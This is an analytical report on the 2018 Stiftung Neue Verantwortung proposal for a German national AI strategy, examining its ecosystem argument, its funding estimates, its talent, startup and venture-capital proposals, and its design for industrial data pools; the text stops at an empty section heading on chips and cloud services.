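# The 2018 Outline for a German AI Strategy by Harhoff, Heumann, Jentzsch and Lorenz

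## How the paper came about and what it argues

In May 2018 the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) published *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a 32-page proposal for a German national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues wrote it for a federal government that had promised such a strategy but had not yet published any part of it. SNV published an English version, *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, in July. This report calls the paper "the outline" because the government used the German word *Eckpunkte* for its own preliminary key points that month.

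The paper's main proposal is that Germany should build an "AI ecosystem", a network of researchers, universities, companies, startups, investors and citizens whose exchange produces innovation.

### The authors and their institutions

In 2018 the economist Dietmar Harhoff was a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich and a member of SNV's executive committee. He also chaired the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the German government. Stefan Heumann sat on SNV's management board. Nicola Jentzsch had written a book comparing credit-reporting systems across countries, and the outline's model for sharing data between companies comes from credit reporting. Philippe Lorenz also wrote about AI in foreign policy.

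SNV, now called interface, was the only publisher of the *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. It works on politics and technological change and receives money from foundations, public funds and businesses. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition is connected to the paper through Harhoff, and its publication list gives SNV as the publisher. In December 2018 the institute pointed readers to the outline as a text by Harhoff "with Stefan Heumann et al." (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2018), which could easily give the impression that it was an institute paper.

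Some of what looks like outside support in the Outline came from the EFI, the commission that Harhoff chaired. The Outline cites the commission's 2018 report in three footnotes, on Germany's weak record in bringing AI to market, on funding from the federal states and foundations, and on computer science in schools. The contact page lists Harhoff's posts at the institute and at SNV, but not his position as EFI chair.

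In the German version, the authors also thank seven people for collaboration, advice and help with the content. Five come from business: Rasmus Rothe, founder of Merantix; Gabriel Matuschka, a partner at Fly Ventures; Torsten Reil, founder of NaturalMotion and an AI investor; Paul von Bünau, managing director of idalab; and Jörg Bienert, founder of aiso-lab. The other two are researchers: Matthias Bethge, a professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning in Tübingen, and the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg. Nobody on the list represents a trade union, a consumer group, a data-protection authority or an established industrial firm of the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized businesses, which the authors particularly want to help. The mix fits the authors' interest in startups and venture capital, though the list doesn't show who contributed which idea.

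### Spring 2018

By then, Germany was late in drawing up an AI strategy. China's leadership aimed to catch up with the United States by 2020, overtake it by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Japan, Canada, South Korea, Finland and the United States had produced or begun work on strategy papers. In France, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani had presented a report of more than 200 pages in March, and the European Commission had just called on member states to draw up national plans.

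On 29 May Chancellor Angela Merkel invited 20 experts from business and science to the chancellery to discuss AI, according to Berlin Policy Journal's *A Question of Sovereignty*. She had just visited technology companies in Shenzhen. One participant recalled her telling the guests, "I'm used to bad news," according to *Germany's falling behind on tech, and Merkel knows it* (Delcker 2018). The ministers for research, economics, labour and transport also came, according to Beckhoff, a maker of machine controls whose managing director was among the experts. Three days later, Harms (2018) reported in *Bundesregierung plant die digitale Revolution* that the government planned to produce key points before the summer break and a full strategy by the autumn, which left a few months for anyone who wanted to influence it. The federal government then named the chancellery meeting as one of the foundations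 of its key points (Bundesregierung 2018).

In February, Heumann had argued in *Die Zukunft des Digitalen* (2018) that the world's growing mass of data is useless without intelligent systems that draw the right conclusions from it. The outline starts from the same premise. On 27 June he and Harhoff presented their proposals in the business daily Handelsblatt. They welcomed the government's new speed but worried that the scramble for research grants would distract from the larger task. In mid-July Harhoff and Heumann (2018) followed with a piece in *Künstliche Intelligenz* on new research alliances.

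### The case for an AI ecosystem

Harhoff and colleagues argue that because nobody can predict how AI research will develop over the next five to ten years, the state should build an ecosystem in which different approaches compete, rather than stake its money on single methods or applications. They also see this as the best answer to the brain drain, the departure of leading researchers to foreign countries or large technology companies, because the best researchers go where such ecosystems exist.

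They support their claim of uncertainty with the example of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. They write that nobody could have foreseen its success, because the breakthrough came only with large data sets and graphics processors. But this is only one case, and they make a forecast themselves when they say they expect deep learning to remain especially important in the medium term. They were right about that, since neural networks still underlie the leading systems, and a government that had bet heavily on them in 2018 would have chosen well.

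The German record does support a complaint about slowness. In a speech at a research summit in March 2019, *Impulsbeitrag zum Forschungsgipfel*, Harhoff said that German policymakers took almost four years to notice machine learning after the breakthroughs of Geoffrey Hinton and others. Google hired Hinton and his team within months of the publication. To do that, Google had to read the paper and act on it, but did not have to predict the result. The example therefore supports the faster research policy that the outline also demands, more than it supports neutrality between methods.

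If the uncertainty is as deep as Harhoff and colleagues think, a government has a reason to spread its money. How widely it should do so depends on its budget, since small grants to every approach may leave all of them too weak to compete abroad. Harhoff and colleagues partly concede this. They want the state to award funds competitively and also to pursue especially attractive approaches "with sufficient intensity". They also favor one approach themselves, and want research funders to give particularly high priority to AI that works with little data.

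The Outline credits its showcase example, the Vector Institute in Toronto, with a central role in making the city a leading AI location. This is also awkward, because the institute deliberately concentrates on deep learning. The example can fit the paper's argument if each institute specialises while the country as a whole keeps its options open. Harhoff and his co-authors probably have this in mind, though they don't spell it out.

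Neutrality between methods does not by itself require an ecosystem, either. A research council can be neutral by awarding grants purely on merit, without any investors or startups. The Outline therefore adds the premise that innovations come above all from networks and exchange. It gives examples but does not compare places with and without such networks. It supports the premise better by observing that even basic AI research often has immediate applications, which gives researchers and companies reason to meet early. Harhoff returned to this point in his 2019 speech, using Donald Stokes's term "Pasteur's quadrant" for basic research inspired by practical use. The term refers to Louis Pasteur, whose work founded a science while solving practical problems.

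The claim about the brain drain is harder to assess. The Outline gives narrower reasons why researchers leave: technology companies offer similar academic freedom, often far better pay, and better data and hardware. A well-funded university could compete on some of these without a surrounding ecosystem. A thriving ecosystem could even make things worse for universities by bringing more companies that recruit from them. The reasoning is also circular. The Outline says that a strong ecosystem attracts top researchers, but it also treats attracting them as an essential indicator of a strong ecosystem. If researchers stayed away, one could always conclude that the ecosystem was not yet strong enough.

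### Does "ecosystem" exclude anything?

The outline has seven building blocks: research, skills, data, computing infrastructure, AI in business, the involvement of society, and international cooperation. Almost any measure to promote AI would fit under one of them, so "ecosystem" may simply mean doing everything at once, without setting priorities.

A strategy that consisted only of research programmes would not meet the outline's criteria, and neither would one that funded only applications whose value is already clear. Harhoff, Heumann, Jentzsch and Lorenz also advise against trying to turn leading researchers into entrepreneurs, and would rather bring them together with people who already know how to build companies. They think a purely German ecosystem would be too small.

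The word "ecosystem" is less helpful for deciding where to put the money. The German initiative appliedAI, in its *Position Paper* (September 2018), called for funding to go to a few AI centres to pool resources. Someone who believes in ecosystems could support this because exchange is easier when people work near each other, or oppose it because the Mittelstand is spread across the country and needs help close by. The German Federal Government (2020) also wrote of expanding "AI ecosystems" when it updated its strategy.

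Harhoff and colleagues answer the charge of vagueness by calling for a strategy with milestones and with indicators that show where the ecosystem falls behind. The indicators they name are the ability to attract foreign researchers, the number and quality of AI patents, publications and visibility at the main AI conferences, venture capital investment, new firms, and the number and growth of companies with strong AI skills. They cite the AI Index, a statistical report on the field first published in November 2017, as a model.

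The list of indicators helps because a government that accepted it could visibly fail. But the Outline sets no target value or date for any indicator, although it describes China's dated goals as ambitious and concrete. None of the indicators measures exchange between researchers, companies and investors, which is supposed to distinguish an ecosystem from a collection of well-funded parts. Counting joint projects or staff moves between universities and firms would have come closer. Germany could improve on every indicator through separate programmes for patents, professors and startups, and the figures wouldn't show whether an ecosystem had contributed.

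### The "third path" and the limits of the outline

In 2018, German and European politicians often spoke of a "third path" for AI, between China's state capitalism and Silicon Valley's market-driven approach. Merkel, quoted in The Economist (2018), contrasted the United States, where private companies largely control personal data, with China, where the state has taken over. Harhoff and colleagues accept the idea of a third path and agree that it must rest on European values, but they object that nobody had explained what it would consist of. They argue that ethics and regulation will not be enough for Europe to hold its own internationally, and that it also needs answers in industrial and research policy.

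Few people would dispute that statement as worded, but they disagreed about emphasis. In *Eine Frage der Zeit*, Siegele (2018) also thought Germany was running behind, but saw its remaining chance in ethics and good rules for the data economy. At the 2019 research summit, Helge Braun, the head of the chancellery, hoped that AI in keeping with European values and the rule of law could become a German trademark, according to the Stifterverband's *Forschungsgipfel 2019* (2019). Harhoff warned the same audience that a world champion in ethics without technical ability is as questionable as a technical champion that disregards privacy.

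The outline is closer to Braun's position than this warning suggests. Harhoff and his co-authors think that verifiable standards for transparency and privacy could become a selling point for German and European AI, and they complain that Germany lags in the research needed to build them. They support their view of the debate with a list of existing ethics initiatives, including the organisation AlgorithmWatch, a Bertelsmann Foundation project and a planned parliamentary inquiry. The list shows that ethics had plenty of attention, but they offer little evidence that it took attention away from anything else.

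Harhoff, Heumann, Jentzsch and Lorenz define AI broadly, as procedures that allow decisions, assessments and actions to be transferred from humans to computers and machines. A hand-written set of rules for approving loans would count, as would a neural network. The broad definition suits their wish not to choose between methods, but it makes it hard to decide what to include when adding up Germany's spending on AI, a problem they run into themselves. By 2019 Harhoff was recommending a much narrower phrase, "prediction machines", from the researchers Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, as a way to calm the debate.

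The outline deliberately leaves some subjects aside. The authors mention ethical questions without discussing them in detail. They say the effects on employment are outside their focus, but later spend several paragraphs on them and conclude that nobody can make a serious forecast. They do not mention military uses. Lorenz (2018) covered those separately in June in *Komplizierter als gedacht*, which argued that German foreign policy should work to outlaw autonomous weapons and oppose the repressive use of AI.

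### The German and English versions

The July text is mostly a translation of the May one, with cuts, some rewriting and a few errors. These are the differences between Harhoff and colleagues in German and Harhoff and colleagues in English that could mislead a reader who has only one version:

| Passage | German, May 2018 | English, July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, on the German debate | Regulation, ethics and research funding dominate it | No such complaint |
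| Outside advisers | Thanks to seven people | No list |
| Colleges that should help regional businesses use AI | Fachhochschulen | "Technical universities" in some sentences, "schools of applied sciences" in others |
| Germany spends less on AI research than Britain or France | A "reasoned presumption" | "Safe to say" |
| Synthetic data for training AI | Already in successful use | Will "eventually" be in successful use |
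| Countries with active startup scenes | United States, Britain, Canada | United States, Britain, China |

Without the complaint, the English summary reads as advice, while the German one reads partly as criticism. The English summary mentions that the government had just published a first blueprint, so the complaint may have been cut because a remark about the state of the debate in May would have looked dated. The English introduction still includes the underlying view, in the sentence about ethics and regulation.

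In May, Harhoff, Heumann, Jentzsch and Lorenz asked for a federal programme to set up AI competence centres at Fachhochschulen, which are universities of applied sciences that focus on practice and on businesses in their region. The confusion over colleges would lead an English reader to assume that the money was meant for Germany's technical universities, which are research universities with different partners.

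"Canada" probably became "China" through a slip in the country code, from CA to CN. The stronger wording on research spending is harder to excuse, because both versions say the total is hard to determine and the authors added no new figures between May and July to justify the greater confidence.

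## Proposals for research, skills and companies

### The funding estimate

In spring 2018 nobody had worked out how much Germany was spending on AI research, so Harhoff and his colleagues made their own estimate from a recent government answer to the Greens in parliament. According to that answer, Deutscher Bundestag's *Konkrete Ziele und Vorhaben der Bundesregierung im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), the federal government had spent over €500 million on AI in 30 years, or roughly €17 million a year. For current spending, they used four items from the same document. The last column divides each sum by the number of years it covers.

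| Federal programme | Total | Term | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research projects in machine learning | €17 million | May 2017 to June 2021 | €4.1 million |
| Competence centres for machine learning | €30 million | October 2017 to June 2021 | €8 million |
| Research projects on automated data analysis | €30 million | October 2017 to June 2021 | €8 million |
| Framework contract for the research centre DFKI | €30 million | January 2018 to December 2022 | €6 million |

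The first three items total €77 million for machine learning. The fourth goes to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a public-private institute founded in 1988. The authors divided the total of €107 million by about four years to get about €27 million a year. At €80,000 per person, that would pay for about 335 researchers, leaving nothing for computers. The DFKI contract runs for five years, but the last column still adds up to about €26 million a year.

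The omissions matter much more. The Outline acknowledges leaving out the federal states, the German Research Foundation (DFG) and private foundations. Baden-Württemberg alone had promised €100 million over several years for its research alliance Cyber Valley. The Outline also excludes three economics ministry programmes then running, worth about €50 million each, on the grounds that AI was not their focus. This is reasonable, though it fits poorly with the paper's very broad definition of AI. Counting all three in full would bring the federal total for 2018 to about €70 million.

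In August, too late for either version of the outline, the research ministry gave parliament a much higher figure of €92.4 million in project funding for AI and data science in 2017. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reprinted it that December in *Zu Ausgaben für Künstliche Intelligenz in ausgewählten Ländern* (2018). The yearly figures from 2009 to 2017 add up to about €700 million, which is hard to reconcile with "over €500 million" in 30 years. The later series includes data science, and the ministry's statistics have no separate category for AI. Harhoff and colleagues call their €27 million conservative in the German version, and it is best read as a lower limit.

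This also weakens the Outline's claim, made without comparable figures, that Germany was probably spending less than Britain and France. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) concluded that differences in definition rule out any reliable comparison between countries. France's plan of €1.5 billion over five years, or €300 million a year, looks far larger than Germany's spending, but it also covered start-ups, and its €400 million for research laboratories would come to only €80 million a year if spread evenly. Britain's research council for engineering and physical sciences was providing £300 million for data science and AI, but the research service does not say over what period. The Outline's claim may well have been right, but nobody could have shown it with the figures available in 2018.

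### Toronto and ELLIS as yardsticks

Harhoff and colleagues describe two institutions whose funding gives an idea of what competing at the top costs. Toronto's Vector Institute had received the equivalent of €131.2 million, more than the €107 million total in the German estimate. The European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) was still a plan, which leading European researchers had proposed in an open letter in April 2018. It was to be an intergovernmental network of institutes with its own doctoral programme. The researchers wanted €100 million to set up each site and up to €30 million a year to run it.

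Neither comparison is quite fair. The Vector figure includes private money and has no stated time period, and the ELLIS researchers were applying for funds. They based their figures on the size of a Max Planck Institute, and Germany already funded dozens of those. In its answer to the Greens, the government named the Max Planck Society as part of the country's AI research, but the €27 million includes none of the society's core funding.

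The two examples still support the authors' view that a few million euros per location would not attract leading researchers. The Outline calls on Germany to increase its research spending "drastically" but does not name a sum. The government later settled on an additional €3 billion up to 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Ein Jahr Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*.

### How to award the money

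Harhoff and his co-authors expect the best methods to emerge from competition for state funding. They mention one-shot learning, where a system learns from one or very few examples, as an alternative to deep learning, which needs a lot of data and energy.

On a small budget, competition between many methods soon conflicts with the Outline's other aim of strongly backing the most attractive ones. If ten approaches shared the 335 researchers equally, each would have about 33, scattered over the whole country. One solution is to give many small grants first and large ones later to the groups whose results hold up. The Outline suggests something like this for prototypes, where further funding should depend on signs of practical use. For research, it does not explain who should decide that an approach has become attractive, or on what evidence. This is a serious gap, because its main complaint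 about German research policy is that policymakers got this judgement wrong for machine learning.

Harhoff, Heumann, Jentzsch and Lorenz also want research policy to react faster, and hope that a planned federal agency for breakthrough innovation will spot promising topics earlier. The Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation (EFI) had recommended such an agency in February 2018, in *Freie Fahrt für mehr Innovationen!*, because existing programmes did too little to encourage risky and visionary projects.

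The government probably did not lack information. In the Bundestag paper *Förderung von Forschung und Entwicklung im Bereich der Informations- und Kommunikationstechnologie* (2018), it listed expert forums, a foresight process, the EFI's reports and science officers at 38 diplomatic missions. Yet Harhoff and Heumann complained in their June Handelsblatt article, hosted by interface, that politicians had overlooked machine learning or dismissed it as hype. If both accounts are right, officials had the information but failed to act on it. In that case, a new agency would help only if it could move money quickly.

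The last condition is the transfer of research into products. Harhoff and colleagues want transfer measures to accompany all state-funded AI research. In the Handelsblatt article, Harhoff and Heumann go further and want funders to consider business links, start-ups founded and marketable prototypes alongside scientific quality. These criteria reward methods that already work. Neural networks would have scored badly in the years before their breakthrough, when they had few commercial uses. In the outline, Harhoff and colleagues themselves warn against limiting support to known applications, and they give agriculture as an example of a field that funders had neglected. The criteria are easier to defend for applied projects than for basic research, but the article does not make that distinction.

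### Researchers and students

Harhoff and colleagues propose a "100 returnees" programme to counter the brain drain, which they think affects postdoctoral researchers in particular. The state would help German universities recruit outstanding researchers from abroad, both Germans and foreigners, with priority for AI and other strategic fields. The programme would go beyond GAIN, an existing network that keeps in touch with German researchers in North America who are considering a return.

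The proposal has no budget. At the outline's rate of €80,000 per person, a hundred people would cost €8 million a year, but the outline also says that technology companies often pay far more than universities. A programme at ordinary salaries would mainly attract people who wanted to come back anyway. It would also do little for postdocs already in Germany, who might reasonably conclude that the best way to get a good position is to leave first. The federal government could not simply create the posts either, because professorships are constitutionally a matter for the states and the universities, as it reminded the Bundestag in August. The same limit applied to the 100 additional AI professorships it promised in November, which are the subject of the Bundestag's *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*.

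The Outline also calls for many more people to learn how to use AI. It proposes that students of engineering, the natural sciences and the humanities take AI modules, and that the states hire more teaching staff at short notice. It cites as a model an initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that builds "bridges" from computer science to other disciplines. Its examples of the benefit are software that classifies skin cancer and software that estimates cardiovascular risk from images. In February, the EFI had similarly called for data science and machine learning to be taught in all subjects.

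Universities had room to expand AI teaching. The government told the Bundestag in April that 20 universities offered AI as a specialism within computer science, and in August it counted 39 degree programmes in data science, compared with 1,676 in computer science. But every new module needs a trained teacher, and these are hard to find. Harhoff and his co-authors observe that universities and companies already compete for the same trained people.

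The Outline for a German AI Strategy calls for children to start computer science in primary school. The subject was compulsory in only four of the 16 states, and only at secondary level. This proposal would take the longest to have any effect, because a child who started school in 2018 would not finish a degree until the mid-2030s. Schools, too, are the responsibility of the states, so a federal strategy could encourage this change but not order it.

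### Fachhochschulen and "AI architects"

Some AI methods were ready for use in 2018 but needed adapting to each company's machines and products. Harhoff and colleagues would give this work to the Fachhochschulen (universities of applied sciences), which could also advise firms in their region. The federal competence centres they propose would give these universities a reason to do it.

The idea makes sense for the Mittelstand, whose firms are often far from the well-known research centres, but its weak point is capacity. In February the EFI had said that universities and Fachhochschulen both needed substantially better basic funding. A college that is short of staff can win a grant for a competence centre and still have nobody free to visit companies. Once the grant runs out, the college also has to fund the advice itself or charge firms that came because the advice was cheap.

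Larger companies, by contrast, have many AI projects that never get past the pilot phase, according to the Outline. This is often because they lack experienced "AI architects", people who can bring together method, strategy, implementation and communication across departments. The German version models the role on software architects. The Outline proposes defining the job profile first and then developing courses for it. According to the *Study for the EFI report*, a summary by acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, the EFI had already recommended training in system design and integration.

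The diagnosis is plausible, since departments sometimes refuse to share their data, but the *Outline* cites no evidence on how many pilots fail or why. Stopping a pilot is the right decision if the data are poor or the finished system would save too little money. The proposed remedy also does not quite match the problem. The *Outline* says that companies lack experienced architects, but a course cannot supply experience, and only management can give its graduates authority over other departments.

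### Jobs

Harhoff and colleagues start their discussion of employment from evidence on industrial robots. Unlike workers in the United States, German workers whose tasks robots took over often found other work in the same plant, but usually at lower pay. Robots thus contributed to the fall in wages' share of national income.

The Outline for a German AI Strategy does not extend this to AI. Many investors and researchers in the field feared heavy job losses, and robotics experts thought AI could automate more than robots had. Labour economists were asking whether new business models would create enough jobs to replace the lost ones, and Harhoff and his co-authors think nobody could know. They therefore want policymakers to concentrate on what they can control, above all education and retraining. They also call for research into which occupations AI will affect most, and for the government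 to consider far-reaching social measures in those sectors.

Harhoff sounded more reassuring in March 2019, when he said in a statement published by the Stifterverband that there was no scientific basis for expecting a catastrophe on the labour market. He expected changes, but saw the real race as between technology and the education system.

The two positions are compatible, but the second is easy to misread. If no serious forecast exists, there is also no scientific basis for ruling out a catastrophe. Retraining is a sensible precaution because most of its benefits do not depend on a particular forecast. It is less helpful for workers like those in the robot evidence, most of whom kept a job but lost pay. The outline proposes nothing for them beyond its general call for social measures.

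### Laboratories and competitive awards

Small and medium-sized firms were already slow to digitise, and the authors fear that AI will leave them further behind. They propose laboratories where such firms can try out AI without large costs or risks. They cite the European Commission's network of Digital Innovation Hubs, which began in 2016, as an example. At the hub in Pisa, a university runs a test farm where agricultural businesses can try out robots.

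A laboratory like this lowers the cost of a first experiment. It does not give a firm usable data or staff who can run the system afterwards, so it could easily produce more of the abandoned pilots that Harhoff and colleagues complain about. It would also tend to attract firms already curious about AI rather than those that see no need for it, which are most at risk. The Outline gives no number of laboratories and no budget, and does not explain how the laboratories would divide the work with the centres at the Fachhochschulen, which would serve the same firms.

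To encourage more innovative companies, the Outline for a German AI Strategy recommends an American model. Agencies of US federal departments invite companies to develop a particular technology, the applicants compete hard, and only those with the most convincing technology and business model receive money. In Germany, start-ups were getting rather little. The government told the Bundestag that companies less than ten years old had received about €245 million from the research ministry's funding for information technology between 2000 and 2017, or 11 percent of what went to companies. It nevertheless described their participation as very high. On average, federal project grants covered 46.6 percent of companies' costs in 2009 but only 38.2 percent in 2017, and a young firm without revenue will struggle to find the rest.

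The American model would help with this only if the awards covered most of the cost, and the outline does not discuss what share they would cover. The model is also hard to reconcile with the outline's aim of leaving the choice of technology open, because an agency that invites bids for a particular product has already made part of that choice. A company that wins an award also still needs a customer. The EFI addressed this in February by proposing that public authorities, whose purchasing runs to hundreds of billions of euros a year, give priority to the more innovative offer. Including that proposal would have made the outline stronger.

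The Outline also cites Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), an American programme for joint projects between small companies and research institutions. Under a similar programme, German companies could use university facilities to develop their prototypes further. This would address a shortage, since few young firms can afford their own research equipment. However, joint projects between business and science were already the main instrument of German research funding, so the change would be smaller than it sounds. The Outline also does not say who would own the results, a question that often delays such cooperation.

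### Venture capital and exits

Start-ups that want to grow need investors who accept a high risk of losing their money. Harhoff and colleagues see a shortage of such venture capital in Germany and propose better incentives for private investors and larger public funds focused on AI. They say the state development bank KfW should invest more in both the founding and growth phases. They add that large German companies must also invest far more of their own money in AI.

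The Outline does not put a figure on the funding gap. Investors put about €4.3 billion into German start-ups in 2017, according to the Greens in Deutscher Bundestag's *Status quo und Pläne der Bundesregierung zur Verbesserung von Start-up- und Gründungsfinanzierungen* (2018), but this total does not show how much went to AI. In June, Harhoff and Heumann were more specific, writing in the Handelsblatt that capital had become easier to find and was now scarce mainly after the initial financing. This supports a larger role for KfW in the growth phase and makes one in the founding phase less urgent. They also recommended considering a "Deutschland-Fonds", based on a Danish model, to steer more private capital to young companies.

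Private capital matters here because European state-aid law tightly limits public venture capital, as the government explained in an answer to the Deutscher Bundestag. The government added that fewer pension funds and similar investors were active in this market than in the United States. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2019) list a grant for private investors and two funds, the High-Tech Gründerfonds and coparion, as public instruments that already existed.

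A public fund reserved for AI would also give every founder a reason to describe their product as AI. According to the ministry, some existing research chairs had already added "artificial intelligence" to their names without new money or a new field of work. More capital also requires more good companies to invest in. KfW (2025) assumes that the supply of venture capital and the number of new start-ups depend on each other, so a fund that grows much faster than the number of promising firms may pay too much for them.

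Investors make their profit at the exit, when they sell their shares to another company or on the stock market. Harhoff and colleagues object that established foreign companies buy successful German start-ups very early, so that the jobs and profits may end up elsewhere. They want economic policy to help new firms stay independent, and Harhoff and Heumann add that the most successful ones should have an easier path to the stock market. Their example is NFon, the first company from the High-Tech Gründerfonds portfolio to go public in Germany.

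Later figures support their concern. According to Startbase's summary of KfW research, 92 percent of start-up exits were sales to other companies, often foreign ones. Only 4 percent were stock-market listings, but the listed companies had 51 percent of the employees at start-ups with a successful exit. The 51 percent share does not prove that a listing makes a company grow, since usually only companies that are already large can go public.

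For most start-ups, a sale will therefore remain the realistic outcome, and it matters who buys them. Harhoff and Heumann blame German corporations for the shortage of domestic buyers, because they like to work with start-ups in their accelerators but often shy away when large sums are involved. The state has little influence over this. It could make foreign takeovers harder, but with few German bidders this would lower the price founders and investors can expect, and so discourage the private investment the authors want to attract.

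## Proposals for data, computing power and regulation

### Competing without the largest data sets

Harhoff and colleagues want Germany's AI strategy to include a data strategy because they think Facebook, Google, Amazon and Alibaba lead in AI thanks to the data they hold. But they concede that Europe cannot win a race for the largest data sets, because companies elsewhere collect data aggressively and process it in ways that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not allow.

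The outline favours competing on machine data. Networked factory machines produce huge amounts of data, and most of it is not about people, so GDPR largely does not apply. But companies can only combine such data if they define it the same way. If one firm measures a motor's temperature at the bearing and another at the casing, a shared column called "temperature" will mislead any system trained on it. The outline therefore gives high priority to data quality and common standards.

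For personal data, the Outline for a German AI Strategy calls for more research into anonymisation, cryptographic checks of where data comes from, and formal privacy guarantees, which are mathematical limits on how much a result can reveal about one person. It places particular emphasis on synthetic data. A statistical office, for example, can build a model of real income records and use it to generate artificial people who resemble the population but do not exist. Synthetic data also spares AI developers from labelling by hand, since a picture generated to show a car can be labelled automatically. However, synthetic records that follow the originals very closely may reveal something about real people, while looser ones are less useful.

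The German and English versions of the outline differ on when funders should favour AI that needs little data. In the German version, Harhoff and colleagues give priority to such systems if they work at least as well as neural networks, a condition missing from the English version. The German wording is more cautious but makes little sense as a rule for funding research, because a method that already matches neural networks with less data hardly needs special help.

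Developers have since trained large language models mostly on text from the open web, much of which a European company could also have collected. OpenAI had neither a search engine nor a social network when it built its first large language models. The Outline was right that Europe would not win the race, but exclusive data explains less of the American lead than the paper suggested, and computing power and money explain more.

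The Outline's preference for methods that need little data has fared worst. Large models can often learn a new task from a handful of examples, but only because they have already trained on enormous amounts of text. Synthetic data has fared much better, and developers now use it routinely.

It is too early to judge the bet on machine data. When Deutsche Telekom announced an expansion of its Munich AI data centre in November 2026, Economics Minister Katherina Reiche said that AI had changed how people process information and would next change how they produce, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. She wants Germany to combine AI with the industrial knowledge it has built up over decades, which is close to what the Outline for a German AI Strategy argued in 2018. Companies including Siemens and Daimler Trucks were already using the centre, and its first stage was full, so German industry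 evidently wants computing power. But neither this demand nor a minister's remarks at a launch event are strong evidence that German industry's machine data gives it a lead over foreign competitors.

### How the data pools would work

Germany's machine data is scattered across thousands of companies, and few of them want to give it to a competitor. The authors' solution is the data pool, a shared store into which several organisations put data and from which they may draw. This is the most detailed proposal in the outline. For a company that wanted to take part, the rules would work roughly like this:

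1. The company supplies data of its own. Under the reciprocity principle, only contributors may query the pool.
2. It states in writing, before it starts, what its analysis is meant to optimise.
3. It chooses a level of quality and pays accordingly. Real-time data costs more than "noisy" data, which the operator has deliberately made less exact. Large companies might also pay more than small ones, for example in proportion to their sales.
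4. If it departs from its stated goal, the operator can exclude it and make its name public. Companies that repeatedly supply outdated, faulty or manipulated data also face penalties.

The fees would pay for the infrastructure and perhaps subsidise basic research or environmental projects. The operator would have to meet strict security requirements, since companies will not share data with a pool that might leak it.

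The reciprocity principle comes from credit bureaus, which have used it for decades to deal with free riders. A bank would like to see other banks' records of bad borrowers without revealing its own. If every bank withheld its records, there would be none to see, so the bureau shares records only with banks that report their own.

Credit bureaus have an easier job than an industrial data pool would, though. Lenders all report much the same thing, namely who borrowed how much and whether they repaid it. Machine data varies from firm to firm and may reveal how a company makes its products. A firm could also gain access to the pool by contributing worthless data, which is presumably why the Outline puts so much emphasis on quality checks.

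Basing a data pool's fees on sales also causes problems. If a pool charged 0.01% of annual sales, for example, a company with sales of €10 billion would pay €1 million and one with sales of €10 million would pay €1,000. This helps small firms, but the large company probably also has the most valuable data, and the fee gives it a good reason to stay out of the pool and use that data alone. A startup with no sales would pay nothing, but if it also had no data, the reciprocity principle would exclude it.

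This is awkward because the outline is meant to help startups. The operator could give new firms access for two or three years before they have to contribute, or let them pay a higher fee instead. Both options would fit the authors' aims, since a firm that pays the full price is not a free rider. The authors do not discuss such an exception.

Tiered prices may also weaken privacy. Harhoff and colleagues explain in a footnote that different methods of depersonalisation produce different amounts of noise. In personal data, this noise protects people, so when a company pays for more exact data, the people it describes may have less privacy. GDPR limits this risk, and it hardly arises with data about machines, which is another reason to begin with machine data.

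Stating goals in advance is a practice taken from science, where researchers can register a question and method with a journal before they know the results. The Outline argues that it would bring companies into line with GDPR and reduce their legal uncertainty. A written goal would certainly help, because GDPR requires a specified purpose for using personal data, but compliance also requires a company to have a legal basis and to use no more data than necessary.

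Registration would suit a manufacturer that wants to predict when a pump will fail, but it suits open-ended research much less. The Outline itself stresses that many uses of AI are still unknown, and a general-purpose language model has no single goal that its developer could register.

It is also unclear how well the sanctions would work. A company that has already copied the data or trained a model on it loses little if the operator excludes it, unless it needs new data. Being named publicly will worry a well-known company more than an obscure supplier. Both sanctions also require someone to discover the breach first, and the outline names no auditor.

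The Outline warns that a data pool could harm competition. Companies could use it to coordinate their behaviour, for instance by watching each other's production, and a dominant firm could use it to improve its own data. The Outline says that the pool's design must prevent this but does not explain how, and its other rules may make prevention harder. Real-time data, the most expensive product, is also the most useful for a cartel. The requirement to contribute data in return would not hinder a dominant firm, which has plenty to contribute. Delaying sensitive data, or releasing it only as averages across many firms, would reduce the risk of collusion but make the data somewhat less useful for AI.

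The Industrial Data Space had already solved part of the technical problem. Twelve Fraunhofer Institutes worked with industry to develop this architecture for secure data exchange, and were testing it in logistics and mobility. The Outline proposes better links between such projects. Incentives also matter, because an architecture lets companies share data but doesn't give them a reason to.

EU lawmakers later took a different approach. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected machines a right to the data those machines generate and lets them have it passed on to other companies. A factory owner can therefore get this data without a pool, but the Act does not combine data from many factories. The rules may change again because the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus" package of November 2025 also covers the Data Act and the Data Governance Act, according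 to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Doubts about free public data

The Outline for a German AI Strategy describes public-sector data, especially data on transport and cities, as very important for AI. But it expresses concern about giving the data away, which, according to the paper, the EU's directive on public-sector information requires. Very large companies can then use the data for free too, while the authorities that would have to clean and publish it get nothing in return. The paper also warns that free data can distort markets, perhaps because private suppliers cannot compete with it on price.

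The point about authorities is the strongest. An office that gains nothing from publishing a good data set will probably publish a poor one, or none. But instead of charging users, the government could give the office a budget for the work. A price would also burden startups more than the large companies the authors are worried about, unless it rose with sales, as in the proposed data pools. The Outline calls for the strategy to fix the incentives quickly but leaves open whether users should pay.

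### Chips and cloud services

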